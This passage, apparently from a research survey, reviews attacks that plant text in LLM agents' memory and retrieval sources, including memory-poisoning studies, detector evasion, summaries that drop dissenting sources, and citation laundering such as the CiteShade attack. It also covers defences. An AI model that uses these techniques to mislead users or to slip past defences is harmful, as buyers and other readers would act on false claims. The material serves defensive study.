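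Four of the five memory systems stored at least part of the planted text in about 98% of runs or more, but retrieval varied widely. A-MEM returned planted content in 90% of later tasks, and Graphiti in 33%. In one run, Graphiti stored the text exactly, but its search returned short facts about how things were related, which left out the planted instruction. Across the five systems, the agent followed the instruction in 8–21% of later tasks. This rose to 9–46% after a language model tuned the text to each memory system.

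A fuller memory made the attack less effective. Yang and colleagues loaded each system with about 50 harmless conversations, then ran tasks from several fields of work. The agent followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. A separate paper also called *MemPoison* (2026), by Gao and colleagues, found that a fuller memory reduced the attack's effect less in Mem0 and MemGPT with GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. Increasing the stored history from 50 to 500 records lowered the rate of corrupted behaviour by 11–25 percentage points, but the rate was still 39–44%.

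A low rate per task can still add up, because a stored entry can influence every task. If the agent follows it with probability p in each of n independent tasks, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5.3% per task, that chance reaches 45% after 11 tasks. After the harmless conversations, Memora's agent followed the instruction in 5.3% of tasks and at least once in 45% of runs.

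False entries can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a poisoned memory may store a record of what it did, creating a second entry with the same content. Such later entries appeared in 18–40% of the retrievals that contained planted content with the untuned text, and in 37–63% with the tuned text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries may make the instruction look like an established practice. The matching entries are a fake consensus inside the agent's own memory, since they all go back to one evidence root.

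The four attack studies differ too much for a simple ranking:

| | Sleeper memory poisoning | GhostWriter | Wang and colleagues' MemPoison | MemoryDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the text arrives | Document | Email or calendar invitation | Conversation | Tool result |
| Models | Six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B | Seven in the model comparison, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash |
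| Written | 64–99.8% (statements) | About 98% | 91–100% | 61–99% (untuned text) |
| Retrieved | 90–95% for related queries | 79–100% with the first two models | 79–98% with the trigger | 33–90% of later tasks |
| Effect on behaviour | 41–74% from start to finish | About 60% | 77–95% with the trigger | 8–21% of later tasks |

The first three studies mostly test what happens when the agent receives the query the attacker hoped for, while MemoryDojo counts every later task, including those that give the agent no occasion to follow the planted instruction. The supplier's position is closer to the one tested in the first three studies. GhostWriter's high rates also come from agents whose memories held only five simulated days of work.

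### Why a stored claim gains authority

When the assistant first reads the supplier's PDF, the source of the claim is clearly the supplier. If the assistant shortens the claim to "supplier passed audit" in its notes, the note no longer shows that the source had an interest in the answer. Six months later, the assistant receives the note as part of its own records, perhaps beside things the buyer really said.

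*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) names this process after the loss of provenance, the record of where a claim came from. An agent reads untrusted material during one task and saves a summary to memory, then in a later task treats that summary as user history, a rule for the work or an earlier confirmation, even though it has no new evidence for the claim. Suspicious wording may disappear along with the source, so the stored version can look safer than the original.

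Where a system puts its memories can add to a false memory's effect. A model trained to rank instructions by source should give text from a web page little authority. But Hermes Agent inserts its memory into the system prompt, alongside the developer's instructions, so a sentence from a supplier's PDF can end up in the most trusted part of the input. A system can also be designed to give memories less authority. ExpeL, one of the five agents in the GhostWriter tests, treats its memories as examples of past work and had the lowest activation rates, at 28–63%.

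### What memory defences cost

Detectors built for prompt injection catch some of these attacks, mainly the ones that contain commands. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, detected 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signals, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. A version of PromptArmor detected 85% of GhostWriter's directive messages and 6% of its descriptive ones.

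Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory attacks. Their conclusion that this brought no meaningful improvement seems too harsh, because PIGuard's detection of attacks without obvious signals rose from 18% to 47% and CommandSans's false alarms fell from 45% to 9%. However, PIGuard's false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%, and all three detectors still missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary content.

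Pulipaka and colleagues added warnings to the assistant's prompt. A plain warning against saving memories planted in outside content did little to protect GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the false memories about statements. An automatically refined warning cut this to 1.2%. When the attacker could adapt the planted text to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

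With these warnings, the models still saved information when users directly asked them to, but that test doesn't cover useful information an agent would normally pick up from its reading. Another defence combines spotlighting with a ban on forming memories from the marked text. If the purchasing agent obeyed the ban, it couldn't store the auditor's genuine finding either.

Torres and colleagues proposed AM-Sentry, which checks entries when the agent saves them and can check them again when it retrieves them. In the strictest version, one language model scores each candidate on seven points, including its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. This version let through about 15% of poisoned entries on three of the models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. When entries were also checked at retrieval,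 the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average for those three models and 20% for Llama.

For the A-Mem agent, the defence lowered a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the reference by only 0.01–0.04 on most models under the stricter settings. But the test simulated a week of office work, and the attackers did not know about the defence. The retrieval check also drops claims from untrusted outside sources if it can't verify them, which could include an honest supplier's certificate.

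Other defences more clearly reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on new entries. Making it stricter cut MemPoison's success from 88% to 40%, but accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. They also had another model paraphrase both new entries and incoming questions. This stopped AgentPoison completely, but MemPoison still succeeded in 77–89% of trials, and accuracy was 76–82%.

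*Utility Under Attack* tested simpler false statements, and a content screen refused none of the 360 poisoned memories. A second defence gave memories from trusted sources a bonus in their retrieval scores. At the chosen weights, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the poisoned memories had gained 0.32 in similarity by copying the query's wording. A bonus large enough to outrank them would also have placed any untrusted memory below even a moderately relevant trusted one, so the agent would have had almost no chance of using true information from outside documents.

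*CAPTURE* (2026) describes the same trade-off for user preferences. Trusting its memory exposes an agent to anyone who can access that memory, but distrusting it stops the agent from learning. If the buyer's policy on certificates seems to change, the agent has to work out whether the buyer changed it or someone planted the change. *CAPTURE* trains a model to estimate whether each change is authentic, which improved both security and learning compared with fixed rules about an entry's age or source. However, the results were too uncertain to establish whether it beats a source-based filter against attackers who adapt to the defence.

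## What disappears when conflicting sources are summarised?

The purchasing assistant can find every relevant document, store nothing false in its memory and still mislead the buyer. Suppose it reads the auditor's report that the factory failed the safety standard, and a rebuttal planted by the supplier that claims the factory met it. When the buyer asks for a one-paragraph memo, the assistant writes that the supplier meets the standard and cites the rebuttal. The citation is accurate, but the memo doesn't mention that the auditor found the opposite.

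A summary has to leave things out. If the sources agree, most of what goes is repetition. If they conflict, the model can choose one, blend them or report both, and only the last option shows the reader that the sources disagreed. The model may lose the disagreement in four ways:

| Loss | What the sources contain | What the buyer reads |
|---|---|---|
| A dissenting source is omitted | The auditor records a failure, and the supplier claims a pass | The supplier passed |
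| Two figures are merged | The auditor counted 14 faults, and the supplier admits to 2 | The factory had about 8 faults |
| A qualification is dropped | One of the supplier's three factories passed in 2023 | The supplier's factories meet the standard |
| A minority view is reported as agreement | Five customers are satisfied, and one reports an injury | Customers are satisfied |

In the second row, the buyer reads a figure that appears in no source. In the third, the supplier doesn't have to lie, because shortening a true claim produces the false one.

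### A recall with two causes

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, gives an example from news reports about a medicine recall. The reports agree that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in Class I, its most severe category, but disagree about what caused the contamination. In one, the company blames a solvent from an outside supplier. In another, FDA investigators trace the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model asked to summarise the reports linked the contamination to the solvent supplier and left out the plant.

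The summary kept only the explanation from the company, which had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. It also dropped the qualification "the company said". A reader who followed the citation would have found a passage supporting the claim and would have had no reason to look further.

Guan's alternative, called CAMS, looks for conflicts before it writes anything:

1. A language model breaks each document into single claims and copies the words that support each one. A program then finds those words in the document and drops any claim whose quotation it can't locate.
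2. The system groups claims that mean the same thing, even if they come from different documents.
3. Another model looks for contradictions among the remaining similar claims, and among claims that share a name or a number.
4. A selector chooses the most important claims. If two of them contradict each other, the policy is to include both sides.
5. The language model writes the summary from the chosen claims and marks which claims each sentence uses. A final check repairs or removes sentences that the quoted words don't support.

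The second step can itself merge different figures, because "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings. CAMS therefore groups two claims only if each implies the other. With this check, 90% of the pairs it grouped belonged together, compared with 71% without it.

Guan tested how often summaries report conflicts between articles, using DiverseSumm, a collection of 245 news stories with about ten articles each. Claude Opus 4.8 did the extraction and writing for CAMS and wrote the summaries for the simpler methods. A conflict counted as reported only if the summary gave both sides and credited each to an article that supported it. CAMS summaries reported 61% of conflicts, compared with 22% for a method that selects passages before writing and 18% for a single request for a summary with citations.

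The 18% doesn't measure the best Claude Opus 4.8 can do, because the single request asked for citations, whereas CAMS had a rule to include both sides. The count is also strict, since a summary that mentioned both causes without crediting their sources would have failed. Still, many people use an assistant this way, asking for a summary without mentioning disagreements.

These rates show how little a reader can infer from a summary that mentions no conflict. Let c be the share of questions on which the sources conflict and s the chance that the summary reports a conflict when there is one. If summaries never invent conflicts, then:

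Pr(conflict | none mentioned) = c(1 − s) / (1 − cs)

Suppose the sources conflict on 30% of the buyer's questions. If s is 0.18, a summary that mentions no conflict lowers the probability that the sources conflict from 30% to only 26%. If s is 0.61, the probability falls to 14%.

### Which source survives

The order of the sources affects which ones shape the summary. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting texts. Some sets, such as those about political disputes, called for a summary covering every side. Others had one correct answer, and in the misinformation sets the model had to find it among true and false evidence.

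For the summaries, they estimated each source's contribution by measuring how much including it raised the summary's probability under a small separate model. They turned these contributions into an imbalance score from 0, where all sources contribute equally, to 100, where one source contributes everything. With two sources, the score is the difference between their shares in percentage points, so a score of 30 means a 65% to 35% split.

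| Model | Imbalance when summarising opposing views | Correct answers despite misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.8 | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.0 | 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.0 | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.5 | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 27.5% |

The imbalance came largely from a preference for whichever source appeared first. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of opposing views, the first source accounted for 35% of the total contribution, when an equal share would have been about 22%. When the sources described different people or things with the same name, the first accounted for 69%, about twice its equal share. All seven models favoured the first source, and shuffling the sources did not remove the preference. An attacker who gets a document to the top of the ranking may therefore benefit both when the retriever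 selects it and when the model writes the summary.

Checking each sentence against the sources would not reveal this. GPT-OSS-20B's summaries of opposing views were among the less balanced, yet the sources supported 92.5% of their claims. Models also seem to encode conflicts that their summaries omit. For most types of conflict, a simple classifier that read Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity could pick the conflicting input from a pair of one conflicting and one consistent input more than 85% of the time.

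Some dissent disappears before the model starts writing. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, a search feature that combines Reddit users' comments into one answer. They asked it 10,000 questions, three times each, and compared the comments it selected with the other comments in the same discussions. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Comments that Reddit marks as controversial were about one-sixth as common among the selected comments as among the others.

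Leaving out an unpopular comment may be reasonable, since users vote down comments that are wrong or rude, but they can also vote down a correct warning. Goyal and colleagues point out that a better writing model could not restore a view that the earlier stages had removed. When two runs on a question from a large community retrieved the same sources, their answers were nearly identical 89.6% of the time, so most of the variation between runs came from retrieval.

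### When most sources agree

A lone dissenter can disappear even if the model reads its text. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested summaries of film reviews, where about 40% of films had critics who directly disagreed about some aspect, such as the script. In one method, the language model received all the reviews and had to combine them as it wrote. In the other, a program first merged the critics' opinions on seven aspects, and the language model only put the result into words. GPT-4.1 then rated from 1 to 10 how clearly each summary showed the critics' disagreements:

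| Model | Combined while writing | Merged before writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that merging first makes the results more stable across models. It greatly helped the two Llama models but made GPT-5 worse on this measure. The ratings come mainly from another language model, though the researchers inspected the summaries of 50 films themselves and saw similar patterns.

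How the program merges opinions matters more for an attack. It looks for the overall description ω that disagrees least with the sources K₁ to Kₙ:

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

d measures how far the description is from one source, and f combines the distances. If f adds them up and each question has two possible answers, the result is a majority vote. Given the supplier's six pages and one auditor's report, "passed" disagrees with one source and "failed" disagrees with six, so the program would choose "passed". This method was designed for honest critics and has no defence against fake consensus.

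CAMS may have a milder version of the same weakness. Its selector ranks a claim higher when it appears in many documents, so six planted pages would raise the supplier's claim. Its rule for conflicts could still lead it to include the auditor's finding, but Guan did not test the system with planted documents.

### Dropped qualifications

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a finding sound broader:

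- a statement about a measured group becomes a statement about everyone
- a past result becomes a present fact
- a description becomes a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Telling the model to avoid inaccuracies raised this to 80. Across prompts, the increase over the original texts was 45–60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o, 69–73 for Llama 3.3 70B and 26–67 for DeepSeek. Summaries by the three Claude models tested (Claude 2, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet) did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

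Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert-written summaries of full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. These models are now more than a year behind the leading ones. A change of tense is also often harmless, and the study checked only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the broader conclusion was justified.

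Models may broaden claims partly because they rate broad claims too highly. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests this after finding that models including ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated general scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did.

Reddit Answers removes signs that a claim is one person's experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the comments it quoted but 0.06% of those in its answers. For example, "This supplier's parts were fine for me" can become "this supplier's parts are reliable", which presents one customer's experience as a general finding.

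### What an attacker gains

In an ordinary list of search results, a misleading page occupies one place and the reader can see the others. But in a summary, as Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) point out in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, one source can shape the whole answer and override the others whatever its rank. If the memo includes the supplier's claim and omits the auditor's finding, the supplier doesn't have to persuade the buyer that the auditor was wrong. A colleague or another agent who later relies on the memo won't see the document that refuted the claim.

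No published study appears to measure this attack directly. Such a study would plant a claim beside a genuine refutation, check that the model had read both, and count how often the summary kept the claim and dropped the refutation. It would also compare planted texts written to exploit the summary with ordinary false ones. Jiang and colleagues come close, but their hostile sources combine false claims with injected instructions, so their tests can't isolate the effect of the claims.

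The studies of honest disagreement suggest what might help an attacker. Models favoured the first source, Reddit Answers favoured formal wording and comments that were already popular, and methods that follow the majority reward repetition. But each result comes from a different system, and nobody has shown that the effects add up. The misinformation tests by Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring the danger. GPT-5, the best model they tested, failed to answer correctly in 38.5% of cases when true and false evidence appeared together. The tests covered question answering rather than summarisation, and the researchers, not an attacker, wrote or chose the false evidence.

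An attacker who controls everything the system reads can succeed even if the summary leaves nothing out. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes such a case, in which a custom version of ChatGPT answered from a collection of fringe physics papers.

### Asking for the disagreement

The cheapest remedy is to ask the model to report conflicts. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, tried this with claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on a night attack in 1462 by Vlad the Impaler on an Ottoman army. The articles disagree about whether the attack succeeded. A language model scored the resulting summaries from 0 to 1:

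| What the prompt asked for | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| A diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| An account by an academic historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Both versions, credited and left unresolved | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model often chose one side's account. All three alternative prompts did far better, so the default behaviour seems to come partly from how people word the request. But the evidence is thin, because the test covered one event, the paper doesn't name the model that wrote the summaries, and the scoring rewarded exactly what the last prompt asked for. The test also doesn't show whether a prompt can recover a conflict hidden among dozens of long documents, which is closer to what a deep-research agent faces.

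CAMS searches for conflicts systematically, but costs about eight times as much as a single request and takes 75 seconds per summary instead of 10. Readers who check the summary recover some of that time, because people verified each claim in 9 seconds, compared with 31 seconds when a summary cited whole passages. Guan recommends CAMS for legal, medical and similar work where readers check the results. It still missed 39% of the conflicts in DiverseSumm, and all its tests used English-language news.

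Yang and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal activity while it wrote, to counteract the first source's influence. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's imbalance on opposing views from 36.9 to 27.7 and raised its accuracy on misinformation from 27.5% to 35.4%. GPT-OSS-20B improved less consistently, and its summaries became slightly less balanced when sources gave different levels of detail, with the imbalance score rising from 21.8 to 24.0. The method requires access to the model's internals, so companies can't use it on closed models they rent.

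### When every dispute looks equal

A system that preserves every disagreement risks false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Journalists have long done this, often because they were trying to be fair. The same work cites 2020 research by Barrera and colleagues suggesting that a false position can sway an audience even when the report fact-checks it.

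One planted rebuttal is enough to create a dispute. A summary that always reports disputes would then make the buyer doubtful, which helps a supplier whose contracts renew by default.

Balanced coverage is therefore the wrong goal when a question has a factual answer. Yang and colleagues use their imbalance score only when every source has something valid to contribute, and score misinformation cases by whether the answer is correct. Creanga and colleagues separate disputes over interpretation, such as whether a war was justified, from factual ones, such as how many people died. They argue that a summary should report conflicting casualty figures without implying that they are equally credible. If one source gives 15,000 deaths and another 1,500, an average of 8,250 misrepresents both sources.

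*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that the models it tested did not fall into false balance when users expressed doubt about established science. However, some resisted only by accident, and their resistance did not carry over reliably to longer conversations or other subjects. The test also concerned questions on which there is a scientific consensus, and there is no consensus about one supplier's audit.

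A summary can report a conflict without treating the two sides as equals if it states who made each claim and how they knew. A single sentence such as "The auditor inspected the factory and recorded a failure; the supplier disputes this" gives the buyer a good reason to prefer the auditor. In the recall example, attributing one explanation to the company and the other to the FDA would have done the same. This works only if the named sources are genuine, and an attacker can invent those too. The buyer's company can limit the damage by suspending the renewal when a summary reports a disputed audit, until someone has opened the auditor's report.

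## How does generated text come to count as evidence?

Suppose the buyer saves the assistant's mistaken memo in the purchasing team's files. The next time someone asks about the audit, the retriever may select that memo, and the assistant may cite it as a company document. This is evidence laundering, in which model-generated text loses the record of its origin and is later treated as an independent source. Anyone who saves or publishes a model's answer can start it, so it doesn't require an attacker.

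Citation laundering happens within a single answer. A planted file leads the assistant to report a pass, but the assistant cites the auditor's report, which doesn't support the claim. The buyer sees a false claim attributed to a trustworthy source.

### From an answer to a source

Evidence laundering works as a loop:

1. A model answers a question wrongly, perhaps because of a planted page or a dropped contradiction, or because it invented something.
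2. Someone turns the answer into a document, such as a memo in a shared folder or a supplier profile on a trade site.
3. The document loses whatever would have identified it, including the model's name, the citations and any caveats.
4. A search engine or company index adds the document alongside pages that people wrote.
5. The retriever selects it for a later question, and a model cites it.
6. Someone saves or publishes the new answer, and the cycle starts again.

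The third step causes most of the harm. If the profile carried a note that a model had written it from the supplier's PDF, the buyer would know to check the PDF. Without the note, the profile and the PDF look like two independent sources, although they share one evidence root.

Circular citation is older than language models. On Wikipedia, an editor may add a claim without a source, a journalist may copy it into an article, and a later editor may then cite the article as proof. A similar problem occurs in networks that combine estimates, where an estimator can receive its own information back inside another's estimate and count it twice. Bara cites 2003 work on this by McLaughlin and colleagues. Enke and Zimmermann showed experimentally in 2019 that people also double count information that reaches them by several routes.

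Wikipedia keeps a public, dated history of its edits, so a reader can check whether the claim was in the entry before the journalist's article appeared. A private conversation with an assistant leaves no such record. A model can also turn one answer into dozens of differently worded articles at almost no cost.

### The no-minting principle

Copied reports add no evidence, and Bara's "no-minting" principle sets a similar limit for summaries, translations and other texts made from a source. Let Θ be the truth, E the original evidence and Y any collection of texts produced solely from E. Then:

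I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

The left side is the information the texts contain about the truth, and the right side is the information the original evidence contains about it. The inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A model can make any number of profiles, summaries and translations from the supplier's PDF, but together they can't contain more information about the audit than the PDF did.

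The limit applies to the total, so a second summary can still add something that the first left out. In Bara's statistical model, the original evidence differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reading of it adds an error of its own with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, averaging m readings leaves an error variance of:

σ² + ν²/m

Taking more readings shrinks only the second term, which is partly why averaging 32 readings of one memo helped so little in Bara's experiment.

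The word "solely" leaves room for an exception, because a language model also draws on what it learned in training. Bara points out that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it. If the supplier's PDF gives the wrong year for a well-known safety standard, the paraphrase may give the right one. The extra information comes from the model's parameters, which then count as further evidence. To rule this out in the memo experiment, Bara checked that the model couldn't estimate the invented companies' revenue from their names.

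Generated text can be more accurate than the average page it draws on without violating the principle. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested articles that GPT-5-nano wrote from random combinations of the web pages Google returned for a question. Another model judged 67% of these articles correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. This may be because each article could draw on several pages that together contained an answer no single page did, or because GPT-5-nano had learned some of the answers in training.

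Neither explanation helps with the audit, because only the auditor inspected the factory and no model's training data included the result. Even when the training data does cover a subject, a model's output may come from an earlier copy of the same claim that a developer collected from the web.

### How often AI search cites generated pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, and about 97% of those came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. The share classified as AI-generated was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

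The true share may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing generated text. If a model wrote all of those articles, Pangram missed 31% of them.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports a much higher figure for ChatGPT. Using a different detector, GPTZero, Druck and Smith classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures include pages that GPTZero labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing. Most of the questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and in June the AI-generated share of references was 45.8% for comparisons and 27.5% for other questions. Because the studies differ so much, their figures don't show that ChatGPT's share rose from 7% to 43%. Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, which has its own prompt-tracking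 tool, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The figures show that major assistants regularly cite generated pages. These pages aren't necessarily wrong, and neither study could identify pages that repeated an assistant's own earlier answers.

### Do retrievers prefer generated text?

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers, which use trained models to judge relevance, often rank generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this source bias. If all retrievers had it, generated text would displace human writing even when both made the same claim.

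Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that a retriever's bias toward generated text depends on how developers train it. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained both human-written passages and generated versions of them. They scored each test by subtracting generated text's share of the top five places from human-written text's share, with place i weighted by 1/log₂(1 + i). A score of −0.10 means that generated text had a 55% weighted share.

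Five of the retrievers were trained on questions paired with passages labelled as relevant. These five favoured generated text in all 70 of their scores, 61 by a statistically significant margin. The other eight gave mixed results. For example, GTE favoured generated text in 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human writing in 12.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of the other retrievers on relevance labels from MS MARCO. Of the 42 resulting scores, 34 moved in favour of generated text. On MS MARCO, Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012 and SimCSE's from 0.384 to −0.053. Huang and colleagues suggest that passages labelled as relevant tend to be more fluent and specific than other passages, and that retrievers learn to score text with these qualities higher, including generated text. Fluency alone seems to explain little, because the correlation between a passage's perplexity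 and its ranking score was only about −0.02 to −0.03.

Generated pages can also dominate a ranking that uses no neural model. Yu and colleagues tested BM25, a long-established method that matches words. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten web pages and added one generated article per round for 20 rounds, using a prompt that asked for articles optimised for search engines. By the end, generated articles made up 67% of the collection but 81% of BM25's top ten results, and 80% of the top ten when a language model did the ranking. The share of correct answers started at 68% and ended at 68% with BM25 and 70% with the language model. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that most of the sources were generated.

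Articles with deliberately altered facts did much worse. They filled 14–24% of the top ten positions under BM25, the language-model ranker selected almost none, and the model writing the answers rarely cited them. But this is a weak test of what a determined attacker could do, because GPT-5-nano wrote these articles without seeing the original pages, and 38% of them were still judged correct.

One commercial product, Google's AI Overviews, may also favor generated text. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), Kakimov and colleagues found that it cited generated documents more often than human-written ones for queries on "your money or your life" topics, such as health and personal finance, even after they controlled for rank.

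### When answers become the next round's sources

Druck and Smith simulated the whole loop. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from a set of sources. The model then expanded one or more of these answers into articles, without their citations, and the articles joined or replaced the sources for the next round. The simulations used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1,019 questions in total.

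They called a set of answers "collapsed" when all ten named the same items or, for questions that didn't ask for a list, when every pair they sampled was a paraphrase. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. These are some of the results for comparison questions:

| How articles entered the sources | Model | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replaced every source each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% |
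| They replaced one source each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% |
| They replaced one source each round | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% |
| They replaced one source each round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% |
| They joined a pool and competed in a search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% |

In one simulation, the question was who the best streamers on Twitch were. The ten answers differed at first, but after five rounds each streamer appeared in all of them or none. One streamer named in half of the first answers ended up in all ten. Nine repeat runs ended with different sets of names, so chance partly determined which names the answers agreed on. When no generated articles entered the sources, the answers did not converge.

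An idealised calculation shows how chance can turn into certainty. Suppose that the assistant reports a pass in 3 of 10 answers, that each round's answers become the next round's only sources, and that the model repeats claims in proportion to how often they occur. The expected share of "passed" then stays the same:

E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ

Random variation still moves the share up or down in each round, until it reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. Because the average can't change, 30% of runs must end with "passed" in every answer. The assistant would then sound certain, although nobody had learned anything new about the audit.

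In the simulations, the models cited some types of source at higher rates than others. Early in the replacement runs, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers, compared with 9.4% of other AI-generated pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. Among sources with top scores for relevance, organisation and directness, the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3%. Druck and Smith suspect that models prefer their own work. But an article based on a model's answer also agrees with what that model would conclude from similar sources, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that agreement from a preference for the model's own style.

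The simulations left out questions with one correct factual answer, and measured how similar the answers became, not whether they were true. They also added no new human writing as they ran. In practice, new writing such as a fresh inspection report could break the loop if the retriever ranked it high enough.

### A false claim with a trusted citation

Guo's CiteShade, a single-author preprint from September 2026, tests whether one planted source can produce a laundered citation even when the model also has the correct evidence. For each question, the model receives two genuine sources containing the evidence for the correct answer and a third source written by the attacker. The attacker chooses a wrong answer and the genuine source they want the model to cite for it.

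The attack has to meet the retrieval and generation conditions of PoisonedRAG, and the model must also attach the trusted source's label to the wrong answer. Another language model writes a short, encyclopaedia-style text that presents the wrong answer as fact. The attacker tries versions on the target model until one works, which takes about three queries, and adds a sentence claiming that the trusted source confirms the answer. The text contains no instructions.

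Guo tested six small open-weight models on 100 questions from each of two collections, MultiModalQA and HotpotQA. These are the results for MultiModalQA. The first column gives how often each model cited the chosen trusted source when there was no attack:

| Model | Cited the trusted source without an attack | Gave the attacker's answer | Gave it and credited the trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
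| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rate of wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%. That figure counts wrong answers whatever they cite, and the model credited the trusted source in only 13% of cases. The highest laundering rate was 84%, for Gemma-4-E4B, but it came from a prompt injection version of the attack, which told the model what to answer and which source to cite. Without any instruction, the same model's rate was 64%.

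Getting a model to adopt the wrong answer was easier than controlling what it cited. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the planted text without its final sentence produced a wrong answer in 55% of cases but a laundered citation in only 1%. The order of the sources also affected citations. Without an attack, this model cited the second source in 25% of answers and the first in 6%. In the version with instructions, moving the trusted source from first to second place raised the laundering rate from 3% to 13%.

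This part of the set-up fits poorly with the attacker Guo describes, who can't reorder the other sources or see what the retriever returns. The added sentence has to name the trusted source's label, and the best results depend on where each source appears. Guo suggests that an attacker could influence the order indirectly, for example through titles or dates, but an outsider would often have to guess.

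Guo also concludes that the models most willing to cite are the most vulnerable. A model that never cites can't launder a citation, but otherwise the table supports this only loosely. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source far more often than Gemma-4-E4B, yet its laundering rate was 9%, compared with Gemma's 64%. Each rate is based on 100 questions, and Guo tested no large or commercial models.

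### Finding the source that drove the answer

A citation shows only which label the model wrote. To find out which source influenced the answer, Guo removes one source at a time and measures how much the model's output changes:

Δᵢ = KL( p(· | Q, S) ‖ p(· | Q, S without Sᵢ) )

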